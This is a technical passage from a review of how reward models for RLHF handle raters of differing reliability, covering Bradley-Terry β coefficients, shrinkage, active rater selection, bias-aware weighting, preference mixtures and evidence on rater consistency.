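$$\frac{\partial}{\partial g}\log\sigma(\beta g)=\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta g)\big)$$

This slope measures how strongly her choice raises the gap. It equals her β times the probability that the model gave to the answer she did not pick.

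| Current state of the fit | Push from a rater with β = 2 | Push from a rater with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers have the same reward | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| She picks the answer that is ahead by 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| She picks the answer that is behind by 2 | 1.96 | 0.37 |

At the start of training, the more reliable rater's comparisons count four times as much because her β is four times as large. Later, her agreement with the model has almost no effect because the model already predicted it, but her disagreement has a large effect. If a rater's β is negative, each comparison moves the rewards in the opposite direction from the rater's choice.

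If either A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, each rater's choice adds that rater's β to the log-odds that the option they picked is better. For example, if both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and one rater with β = 2 picks A while three raters with β = 0.5 each pick B, the posterior log-odds that A is better are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is a probability of 62%.

Hosseini and colleagues multiply each rater's update to the reward model by the size of β a second time, so the update grows with β². This departs from maximum likelihood. They do it because all raters start out equally trusted, and the extra factor reduces the random raters' influence to almost nothing sooner, while the estimates of β are still moving apart. In the walking task with two random raters, the agent reached a score of about 950 with the extra factor and levelled off at about 550 without it.

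### Which rater to ask

A rater with a higher β gets more weight, but her answers aren't always the most useful. The Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about the size of a gap d, and with n answers the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × information). Under Bradley-Terry, an answer whose log-odds are βd has information p(1 − p) about those log-odds, where p = σ(βd). Changing d by a small amount changes the log-odds by β times as much, which adds a factor of β²:

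$$I(d)=\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

For a gap of 1, this gives the following values.

| β | Picks the better answer | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

A comparison gives little information about the gap when β is small, because the rater's choices barely depend on the gap. It also gives little when β is large, because she picks the better answer almost every time, whether the gap is 1 or 2. I(d) peaks where the derivative of its logarithm with respect to β is zero, which gives βd × tanh(βd/2) = 2. The solution is βd ≈ 2.4, where she picks the better answer 92% of the time. The best rater therefore depends on the pair, with β = 8 best for a gap of 0.3 and β = 1 best for a gap of 2.4. Measuring a gap of 1 to within a standard error of 0.2 takes about 57 comparisons from a rater with β = 2.4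 and 127 from one with β = 1.

All this applies when a developer wants to estimate the size of the gap. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better should always ask the rater with the highest β.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* uses these considerations to choose which teacher to ask. For each pair, the program calculates how much each teacher's answer is expected to improve its estimate of the reward, then asks the teacher with the largest expected improvement. In the test, the reward for a restaurant was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether it served vegan food. The 21 teachers had β's evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and each run had 100 questions about random pairs. Over 100 runs, this method learned the weights better than always asking the most rational teacher, asking a random one or asking the one with β = 1. The program started with high-β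 teachers to learn the direction of the preferences, then moved to lower-β teachers to learn their strength.

The scale of the rewards in this test favoured less rational teachers. Weights ran from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so the typical difference in reward between two random restaurants was about 30, by a rough calculation. The most informative β for a difference of that size is 0.08. Even a teacher with β = 0.2 would pick the better restaurant more than 99% of the time. With smaller differences, the most rational teachers would have been the best choice more often.

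The method also assumes that every teacher's β is known. We can infer from a mistake that a gap is small only if we know how often the teacher makes mistakes at each gap. If β has to be estimated from the same answers, a mistake could equally mean that the teacher is less rational than we thought. If β is known only up to a common factor, the program could still pick teachers who are right about 92% of the time on a pair, since that depends only on the log-odds, but it would learn only the ratios of the gaps.

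### Raters with few answers

Many raters in a large project may give too few answers for a reliable estimate. Suppose a rater judges five pairs with a gap of 1 and always picks the better answer. The maximum-likelihood estimate of her β is infinite, but a rater with β = 1 would do the same 21% of the time. Taking the estimate literally would let a newcomer with a lucky start overrule everyone else.

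Shrinkage pulls such estimates towards the average of the group. A simple way to do this is to give each β a bell-shaped prior, centred on the group mean, and choose the value with the highest posterior probability. The shrunken estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\hat\beta/s^2 + m/v^2}{1/s^2+1/v^2}$$

where s is the standard error of the rater's own estimate β̂, m is the group mean and v is the standard deviation of β across raters. The table shows what the full calculation gives if m is 1, v is 0.5 and all gaps are 1.

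| Better answer picked | Maximum likelihood | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.27 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 100 of 200 | 0 | 0.07 |

A rater who answers at random therefore keeps more than half the average weight after ten answers and loses nearly all of it after 200. Reducing the weight faster would penalize raters too heavily for bad luck.

The group's mean and spread can be estimated from the raters who gave more answers. The estimates of these raters' β's vary more than the true values, because each contains sampling error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a typical standard error of 0.5, the true standard deviation is about √(0.7² − 0.5²), or 0.49.

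Shejole and colleagues also put a bell-shaped prior on each worker's β, mainly to keep the calculation stable. The centre of such a prior matters most for new raters. Centring it on zero treats them as answering at random until their comparisons indicate otherwise, whereas centring it on the group mean treats them as typical.

Shrinkage doesn't help when a large network orders every training pair as its rater did, because then every rater looks perfectly rational, even those who clicked at random. Developers can avoid this by fitting the rewards to one part of the data and estimating each β from the rest.

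## Can rationality be allowed to vary from question to question?

Using one β per rater means assuming that a tax lawyer judges a contract and a love poem equally well. Letting β vary with the question removes that assumption, but the variation has to be limited, because if every pair of answers has its own β, choices carry no information about the size of any reward gap.

Xing proves this in a few lines. Let ℓ be the log-odds with which raters prefer answer i to answer j, and take any rewards v that put the majority's choice higher in every pair. Now give each pair the coefficient

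$$\beta_{ij}=\frac{\ell_{ij}}{v_i-v_j}$$

The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so β is positive, and multiplying β by the gap gives exactly ℓ. The rewards v therefore reproduce every pick rate, whatever the size of the gaps.

In one version of Xing's three-answer example, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. With a single β and equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B gets the highest reward even though raters prefer A to both B and C. With a separate β for each pair, the model can fit all three percentages exactly.

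| Rewards of A, B and C | β for A and B | β for A and C | β for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1.01, 1, 0 | 40 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2 |

If the rationality coefficient can vary freely from question to question, A still ranks first, but it could be slightly better than B or a hundred times better. If raters may also have a default bias towards one answer in each pair, the ranking is undetermined too, because some choice of biases makes any rewards fit the comparisons, including rewards that rank C first. Using a bigger network or collecting more comparisons can't determine the ranking or the size of A's lead.

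Real votes depart from a single β, though not by much on average. Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, to test whether log-odds add up along chains of comparisons, as Bradley-Terry requires. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke this rule, while sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5% (p = 0.008). The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote. Each log-odds figure averages over many prompts and voters, which could hide larger variation in β. If voters want different things, this averaging could also produce the departures from the rule even when β is constant.

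A varying β is therefore useful only if it depends on something the developer can observe and many comparisons share, such as the topic or the rater's background.

### Expertise by topic

An early attempt, *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), made β a function of the two options a teacher compares. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each with a β that followed a bell curve centered on one region of a task. The learner was PEBBLE, the method that Hosseini and colleagues later built on. With randomly chosen teachers, the final average scores were 396 for balancing a pole and 259 for making a simulated figure walk. Always asking the teacher with the highest β for the comparison at hand raised the scores to 756 and 890. The pole result is uncertain because the standard deviation across five runs was over 330.

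Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours was meant to avoid these, but it lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because comparing similar behaviours gives the program little information. The program also received every β in advance. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this wouldn't be feasible with real people, and left estimating β to later work.

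Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate β by topic from data. They set out three models, each a special case of the next. The first gives every rater a β of 1, the second gives each rater their own β, and the third gives each rater a separate β for each topic. For PRISM, the feedback dataset with the South African question, they sorted annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, for a total of 308 coefficients.

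The model fixes the unit of reward by setting every group's β to 1 on the first topic, though fixing one coefficient would have been enough. Fixing all 14 also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. If one group picks the better answer in a pair 80% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time, the model can't fit both.

Comparisons of rationality between topics, or between raters who judged no pair in common, depend on the form of the reward. Here the reward is a weighted sum of 3,072 features from a language model, with the same weights for every topic. If the reward function were flexible enough to shrink the gaps between legal answers without changing those in other topics, the choice between "raters are bad at law" and "legal answers are close in value" would again be arbitrary.

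Once they have the coefficients, they use them to choose which question to ask and whom to ask. If z is the difference between two answers' features, one comparison adds

$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

to a running matrix of information about the reward weights. This is the Fisher information from one rater's answer, extended to many weights. The program picks the combination of question and rater that most increases the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the region of plausible weights.

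In a simulation with 20 raters, five topics and 1,000 answers, most of the reduction in error came from letting the program choose the questions. The average error in the weights was 3.30 when the program chose neither questions nor raters, 2.16 when it chose only raters, 1.48 when it chose only questions and 1.25 when it chose both.

The gains on PRISM were smaller. When reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons picked one response per question, the average human score of the picks was 69.7 with both kinds of selection and 68.7 with random selection. With larger batches, choosing only the raters did slightly worse than choosing at random (69.1 against 69.3).

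The theory in *Dual Active Learning* treats every β as known. In a robustness test, the method still performed well when errors of up to 3 were added to β values between 0 and 2. But every error increased β, and the errors were used only in choosing what to ask.

### Rationality as a function of the rater's profile

Liu, Lu and Sun let β depend on a profile x of the rater, such as age, education and experience with language models:

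$$\beta(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma\cdot\psi(x)$$

The vector ψ(x) lists features of the profile, and the fit learns their coefficients γ along with the reward weights. The baseline ψ₀ is a known function that must not be zero everywhere. Without it, doubling γ and halving all the rewards would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

Suppose the baseline is 1 for everyone and the only feature is whether the rater is an expert. If non-experts have log-odds of 0.8 on a pair and experts have log-odds of 2, then the reward gap is 0.8, experts have a β of 2.5, and γ is 1.5. The baseline sets the unit of reward by giving non-experts a β of 1. This works only if no weighted sum of the features equals the baseline. If experts and non-experts each had their own feature, the two features would add up to the baseline, and the reward scale would again be undetermined.

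On real data, the first entry of the profile serves as the baseline, so its coefficient is fixed at 1. This is safe if the entry raises β. But if its true coefficient is, for example, −0.5, the fit has to multiply every β by −2 and every reward by −0.5 to make the coefficient 1, which reverses the ranking of answers.

#### Fitting the two parts

The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the reward weights when γ is fixed, and in γ when the reward weights are fixed, but it isn't convex in both together. Suppose 73% of raters pick A from a pair. A β of 4 with a reward gap of 0.25 and a β of 0.25 with a gap of 4 both fit perfectly, with an average loss of 0.58. Halfway between these fits, β and the gap are both 2.125, the predicted pick rate is 99%, and the loss is 1.23. If the loss were convex in both together, the midpoint of two best fits could not be worse than either.

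Their solution is alternating gradient descent, in which each round takes one small downhill step in the reward weights and then one in γ. They prove that this converges to the true values, up to sampling error, if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly. The printed formulas for the steps leave out ψ₀, so code that followed them literally would fit the version with no fixed scale.

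#### Wider confidence intervals

Estimating β makes the rewards less certain. Suppose a reference group and a second group, each with 100 raters and a β of 1, judge a pair with a reward gap of 1. If the developer knows β for both groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.16. If she has to estimate the second group's β, the standard error rises to 0.23, because that group's answers determine only the product of its β and the gap, and so add nothing to the estimate of the gap itself. With more pairs, the second group's answers would still help estimate the ratios between gaps.

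In general, the information about the reward weights θ falls from I_θθ to

$$I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta}$$

where the subtracted term is the part that a change in γ could explain equally well. In simulations, 95% intervals built this way contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time.

Liu, Lu and Sun then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using features from a small language model. The coefficient was 0.28 for raters aged 55 to 64 relative to the baseline group, 0.20 for people somewhat familiar with language models, and −0.08 for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English had a coefficient of only 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.014.

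That interval looks too narrow. The information one answer gives about β is at most a quarter of the squared reward gap. With about 34,000 training comparisons, an interval of ±0.005 would need typical gaps above 4, but the paper's two example pairs have estimated gaps of 0.02 and 1.55. One possible cause is that the intervals were calculated as if all the pairs were independent. Annotators scored up to four responses per question, and the researchers turned those scores into pairs. Four scores give six pairs, some of which follow from the others. I would trust the larger differences between groups more than the tiny ones.

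The intervals for rewards are much wider. In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for their difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. The paper counts such a pair as a tie. Under that rule, one language model had a win rate of 50.4% against another on 805 prompts, with each tie counted as half a win, so it had six more wins than losses.

These intervals also allow a pessimistic rule for choosing the best of N answers, which is to pick the one with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimated reward. If one answer has an estimated reward of 1.2 ± 0.9 and another 1.0 ± 0.3, the rule picks the second, because its lower limit is 0.7 and the first one's is 0.3.

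A separate reward model scored the picks for five values of N and four versions of best-of-N. The pessimistic rule did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. For example, it scored 254.7 against 253.0 with 20 answers, and 249.7 against 244.3 with 128. The experiment has no fixed-β reward model for comparison, so the gain may come from caution in general rather than from the varying β. β depends only on the rater's profile here, so a rater who is good at law and bad at mathematics has the same β for both.

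### Lowering β when an answer looks biased

Horter and colleagues go further and let β depend on which answer the rater picked. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k\,(c-D)\big)$$

where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For their larger dataset they used k = 30 and c = 0.4, so β is 0.95 at D = 0.3, 0.5 at D = 0.4 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. Someone with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β, even though the question invites a mistake.

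They tested this on BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and on CogBias, which has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases after they removed stereotyping. They reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer, and simulated the raters. In the main test, every question had three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and a language model on the rewards. The table shows how often the language model then gave the correct answer on CogBias.

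| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 42.4%. On BRU, the trained model scored 49.2% with the judge and about 10% without, but the test had only 21 questions, and the gain over the untrained model wasn't significant. An ablation in the appendix gives 54.6% for what appears to be the same formula, so differences of a few points mean little there.

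Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as the theory predicts, because a fixed β only rescales the rewards. Making β depend on the question alone wouldn't help either. As long as β is positive and the same for both answers, the best-fitting reward gap for a pair favors the majority's choice, which here is wrong three times out of four. In the BRU ablation, a version that used only the judge's view of the question scored 9.4%.

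The method can overrule a majority because it gives the two answers different coefficients. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and suppose a question has one correct label with coefficient β_c and m biased labels with coefficient β_b. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta_c\,g)-m\log\sigma(-\beta_b\,g)$$

At g = 0, the first term pushes g up with strength β_c/2, and the second pushes it down with strength mβ_b/2. The loss is convex in g, so the correct answer ends up ahead exactly when β_c is more than m times β_b. With coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05, the correct answer falls behind only when there are more than 19 biased labels.

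The gains then depend on the judge's accuracy. It identified the biased answer 82% of the time on CogBias, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to flip its scores where it was systematically wrong. Compared with a fixed β, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues don't report a comparison with training on the judge's own preferences instead of the human labels, which would be a natural one because the judge already picks out the better answer.

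### A coefficient inside the logistic function or a weight outside it

A choice model has to give the two possible answers probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the correct answer to the Linda problem has a reward 2 higher than the biased answer, and β is 0.95 if the rater picks the correct answer and 0.05 if she picks the biased one. The formula gives the correct answer a probability of σ(1.9), or 87%, and the biased answer a probability of σ(−0.1), or 48%. These add up to more than 100%, so the formula can't describe how anyone chooses. The coefficients by topic and by profile don't have this problem, because they are fixed before the rater answers.

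What the judge's β does is weight the comparisons, and there are two ways to do that. Horter and colleagues put the coefficient inside the logistic function, so the loss is −log σ(βg), where g is now the fitted gap between the chosen answer and the rejected one. A developer could also leave the model alone and put a weight w outside, which gives −w log σ(g). An inside coefficient acts as a rater's own β does, while an outside weight multiplies the push of an ordinary comparison, so each comparison pushes the gap up with strength

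$$\text{inside: } \beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\qquad\qquad \text{outside: } w\,\sigma(-g)$$

| Current gap in favour of her choice | Ordinary comparison | β = 0.25 inside | Weight 0.25 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying a distrusted comparison's loss by 0.25 and setting its β to 0.25 have the same effect when the two answers' rewards are equal. Both reduce the gradient on the reward gap to a quarter of its ordinary size. As the preferred answer's reward rises above the other's, the weighted loss keeps the gradient at a quarter of the ordinary one. With a β of 0.25, the gradient shrinks much more slowly, and beyond a gap of about 2.3 it is larger than the gradient from a trusted comparison with a β of 1 and the same gap.

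A less trusted comparison can therefore end with a larger reward gap than a trusted one. For a pair with a single label and a penalty of 0.005 times the squared gap, a trusted comparison with a β of 1 ends at a gap of 3.4. Multiplying the loss by 0.25 reduces the gap to 2.3, but using a β of 0.25 inside the sigmoid raises it to 5.3. With a penalty ten times stronger, the gap stops growing before this reversal occurs, and the three gaps are 1.6, 0.8 and 1.1 respectively.

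If raters are merely noisy, a lower β should lead to a larger inferred reward gap, because unreliable people would rarely agree about a small one. But if the judge lowers β because of a suspected bias, the raters' agreement isn't evidence of a large gap, and the weight should multiply the comparison's loss instead of the reward gap.

The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because every question with suspect labels also had a trusted label with the opposite preference. In ordinary preference data, most pairs have only one label, so no other label contradicts it.

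An outside weight that depends on the answer has a simple interpretation. If a share p of the labels favour the correct answer, with weight w_c, and the rest have weight w_b, the best-fitting gap is

$$g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{w_c}{w_b}$$

A proper choice model would give this result if raters had a β of 1 and a constant pull towards the biased answer, of size log(w_c/w_b), added to the reward gap. This pull is the same kind of default lean that lets any rewards fit the data when it is unrestricted, but here its size comes from the judge.

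The size of the second term depends heavily on k. With three biased labels to one correct label, the first term is −1.1. If the judge gives D = 0.3 to the correct choice and D = 0.5 to the biased one, k = 30 makes the second term 3, and the correct answer wins by 1.9. With k = 10, the second term is 1, and the biased answer wins by 0.1. Horter and colleagues tuned k on validation questions with known correct answers, which a developer collecting opinions on essays or advice usually doesn't have.

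## Does a low estimated rationality mean noise or disagreement?

A separate β for each pair can fit Xing's three-answer example exactly, but so can a population of raters with no noise. Suppose 60% of raters put A first, the other 40% put it last, and 88% of each group prefer B to C. Then A is picked over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, even if every rater would give the same answers again tomorrow.

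Disagreement can also look like noise on a single question. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B with a reward gap of 2, and the other 25% prefer B just as strongly. Everyone has β = 1, so each rater picks her own favourite 88% of the time. The pooled pick rate for A is

$$0.75\,\sigma(2)+0.25\,\sigma(-2)=0.69$$

and its log-odds are 0.80. A developer who assumes that all the raters share the gap of 2 would estimate a β of 0.4, although nobody in this population is that unreliable. If she fixes β at 1 instead, she gets a gap of 0.8.

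### Lapses, flipped labels and bias

Other things can lower pick rates too. A rater may sometimes lapse and pick at random, regardless of the reward gap. Some labels may be reversed, for instance because she clicked the wrong button. Or a bias, such as a liking for long answers, may make every rater more likely to pick B. In the table, d is the reward gap in favour of A.

| Cause | Probability of picking A | Limit at very large gaps |
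|---|---|---|
| Low β | σ(βd) | 100% |
| Lapses at rate ε | (1 − ε)σ(βd) + ε/2 | 1 − ε/2 |
| Labels flipped with probability φ | (1 − φ)σ(βd) + φσ(−βd) | 1 − φ |
| A share m of raters with reversed rewards | (1 − m)σ(βd) + mσ(−βd) | 1 − m |
| Bias of size b towards B | σ(βd − b) | 100% |

The formulas for flipped labels and reversed raters differ only in the letter that stands for the fraction flipped or reversed. Lapses fit the same formula, because a random pick matches the rater's real choice half the time. A lapse rate of 50% therefore gives the same pick rates as flipping 25% of the labels or reversing 25% of the raters.

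The next table sets each cause so that raters pick A 69% of the time at a gap of 2.

| Gap in favour of A | β = 0.4 | β = 1 with 50% lapses, 25% flips or 25% reversed raters | β = 1 with a bias of 1.2 towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 2 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 83% | 74% | 94% |
| 8 | 96% | 75% | 99.9% |

Lapses, flips and reversed raters cap the probability of choosing the higher-reward option at 75%, as Crowd-BT does, whereas with a low β that probability still approaches 100% as the reward gap grows. Estimating β from the third column gives 0.40 at a gap of 2, 0.26 at a gap of 4 and 0.14 at a gap of 8. An estimate that keeps falling as the gap grows suggests that something other than a low β is affecting the choices.

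Christiano and colleagues assumed a lapse rate of 10% in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which limits how much a careless click can distort the fitted rewards. If β = 1 and raters never lapse, a rater picks the worse answer at a reward gap of 8 only 0.03% of the time, so one such label pushes the fitted gap down with a gradient of almost 1. With 10% lapses, the gradient is 0.006.

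The assumed lapse rate also changes the inferred rewards. If 94% of raters pick A over B, the inferred reward gap is 2.75 with no lapses and 4.49 with a 10% lapse rate. If 97% pick A, no finite gap fits a 10% lapse rate, because the model can then predict at most 95% choosing A.

Bias can look like noise when its direction varies between comparisons. Suppose raters favour whichever answer appears first, by 2 in log-odds, and the developer randomises the order. If the better answer is ahead by 2 on the same scale, raters pick it 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 74%, compared with 88% without the bias, which looks like a lower β unless the dataset records the order.

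### Data that separate the causes

Pick rates on chains of comparisons give some evidence about whether a low β reflects noise or disagreement. If A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2, a β of 0.4 predicts that 83% will pick A over C, while in the mixed population 74% do. But a β that varies between pairs could also produce a rate below 83%.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, works out which patterns of choices each explanation allows. Suppose 90% of answers favor A over B, 90% favor B over C, and only 60% favor A over C. One person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce this pattern, but differing tastes alone could not. If everyone answered consistently, at least 80% of people would prefer both A to B and B to C, so they would also have to prefer A to C. Si proves that differing tastes still can't produce the pattern when people also make mistakes, as long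 as the mistakes depend only on differences in utility.

In the reverse case, the choices form a cycle. Two thirds of people choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce this cycle without any noise, but no single ranking does.

Si then analyzed data from two experiments. In one, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The last figure could be low because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, or because 39% of people like the fruit snacks best. In both experiments, differences in taste explained the data better than differences in how hard the options were to compare.

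A developer needs to know which answers came from the same person to distinguish reversed tastes from lapses or flips. The table compares three populations that all pick A 69% of the time. The similar pair has the same gap and divides the raters in the same way. The control question has a gap of 8, and all raters prefer the same answer.

| | β = 0.4 | Half of all answers random | 25% of raters reversed |
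|---|---|---|---|
| A rater gives the same answer when asked again | 57% | 57% | 79% |
| After one minority pick, she makes another on a similar pair | 31% | 31% | 66% |
| She passes an easy control question | 96% | 75% | over 99.9% |

The measure in the second row doesn't require repeating questions, but it needs several answers from each rater. It also assumes that lapses are spread evenly across raters. If half the raters always click at random and the rest have β = 1, the figure rises to 43%, because a rater who has made one minority pick is more likely to be a random clicker. Random clicking cannot raise it above 50%, so a figure of 66% must come from a stable preference or a stable error.

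Repeated questions also have a weakness, because a rater who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. No choice data can distinguish lapses from flips if both occur independently on each answer, because their formulas give the same choice probabilities at every reward gap.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that some distinctions between kinds of disagreement can't be recovered from anonymous two-way choices, however good the estimator. One is whether raters had a preference at all. Raters might pick A 69% of the time because 38% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 62% have no preference but must choose, so they split evenly.

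### When mixtures are identifiable

A mixture model treats the raters as several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards, and estimates the groups' sizes along with the rewards. Fang and colleagues call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". With two groups and n answers, 2(n − 1) reward gaps and one group size must be estimated from n(n − 1)/2 pick rates. Four answers give too few pick rates, six for seven unknowns, while five answers give ten for nine.

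Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that with five or more answers, the equations almost always have a unique solution, except that the two groups can be swapped. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a population split evenly between two groups with exactly opposite rewards, where every pick rate is 50% however large the reward gaps are.

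The theorem assumes that we know the exact pick rate for every pair, but reward-model data usually contain each answer only once. Earlier results mostly relied on richer data, such as several comparisons known to come from the same group. Recording rater identities gives developers data of this kind, which is a good reason to do it.

Identifying a mixture doesn't establish what caused it. If 25% of answers are estimated to follow reversed rewards, they could come from a quarter of the people, or from everyone giving reversed answers a quarter of the time. The reward scale also remains arbitrary within each group.

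### What a single reward recovers

Most developers fit one reward function even if the raters disagree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the fit then converges to. If p is the true pick rate for a pair, p̂ is the fitted one and f is the pair's share of all comparisons, the expected loss is

$$\text{loss}=\text{constant}+\sum_{\text{pairs}} f\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

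The fit therefore finds the Bradley-Terry pick rates closest to the real ones in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Xing's least-squares result approximates this when log-odds are small.

In the cycle with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward if the pairs are equally common. It then predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, as it would for raters with β = 0, even though every rater is perfectly consistent. If A and B are compared eight times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, which matches the majority preference on the common pair but reverses it on the other two.

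A larger network doesn't remove the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the network's representation becomes more detailed. The other comes from disagreements that no single reward can fit, and it tends to grow, because telling more answers apart exposes more preference cycles. On synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

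Pukdee and colleagues also describe data that satisfy Bradley-Terry without any raters. Some developers make comparisons by drawing the "chosen" answer from a good generator and the "rejected" one from a bad generator. If the two draws are independent, Bradley-Terry holds exactly, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of writing it to the bad generator's. A small reward gap then means that the generators are alike, and doesn't reflect any rater's care or taste.

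### Scale and taste in econometrics

Economists call differences in β between people "scale heterogeneity" and differences in what people want "taste heterogeneity". Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy and brevity. The weights estimated from three raters' choices are 2 and 1 for the first rater, 1 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.5 and 2 for the third. The third rater must have different tastes from the other two, because changing β doesn't change the ratio of the weights. The second may have half the first rater's β, or may care half as much about both qualities.

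In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) write that most applied models let the weights vary between people along a bell curve. They added a personal scale factor that multiplies all of a person's weights, and compared models on ten experiments in which people chose between products such as mobile phones and holidays, or between medical procedures. Two standard measures of fit, which penalise extra parameters, favoured a model with scale differences in all ten experiments. In three, the favoured model had scale differences only. The scale factor seemed to matter more for medical tests and phones than for pizza delivery or holidays, which Fiebig and colleagues tentatively link to the complexity of the choice.

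Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but deny that the better fit of a model with varying scale shows this. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a random scale factor gives a more flexible distribution, which could fit better even if everyone had the same β. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that choices can't distinguish scaling a person's noise from scaling all her weights, so the dispute is about how to interpret the better fit.

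In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) explain how differences in taste can look like differences in scale. People who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, so both weights are high for some people and low for others, as they would be if people differed in scale. Some models allow people to differ only in scale, such as a reward model with one reward function and a separate β for each rater. The estimated scale then reflects at least some of the variation in taste, so a low β is weak evidence of carelessness.

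Hess and Rose exempt two approaches from most of their criticism. One ties scale to something the researcher can measure, such as the difficulty of the choice, though differences in taste can still distort the result. The other adds a second kind of data that also depends on scale.

### How consistent are raters?

Direct evidence on noise comes from asking the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels aren't preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

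- non-attitudes, where the rater has no view but answers anyway
- preferences constructed on the spot, which depend on what the question brings to mind
- artefacts of the task, such as misreading it
- genuine preferences

Some annotators scored nearly the same material twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the gap was that large in 36% of 673 pairs. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

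Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated material was identical but the scores conflicted. They called 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. They classified the cases mainly by content. A greeting, for example, gives no basis for a preference, so the split partly reflects how many greetings were in the sample. Unstable scores may also overstate the noise in comparisons, because an annotator who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another may still prefer it to the alternative on both days.

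In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against symmetric noise. But random scores average about 50, so if careful annotators average well above 50, random answering would produce a shift in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves the reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is discouraging for attempts to predict β from a rater's profile.

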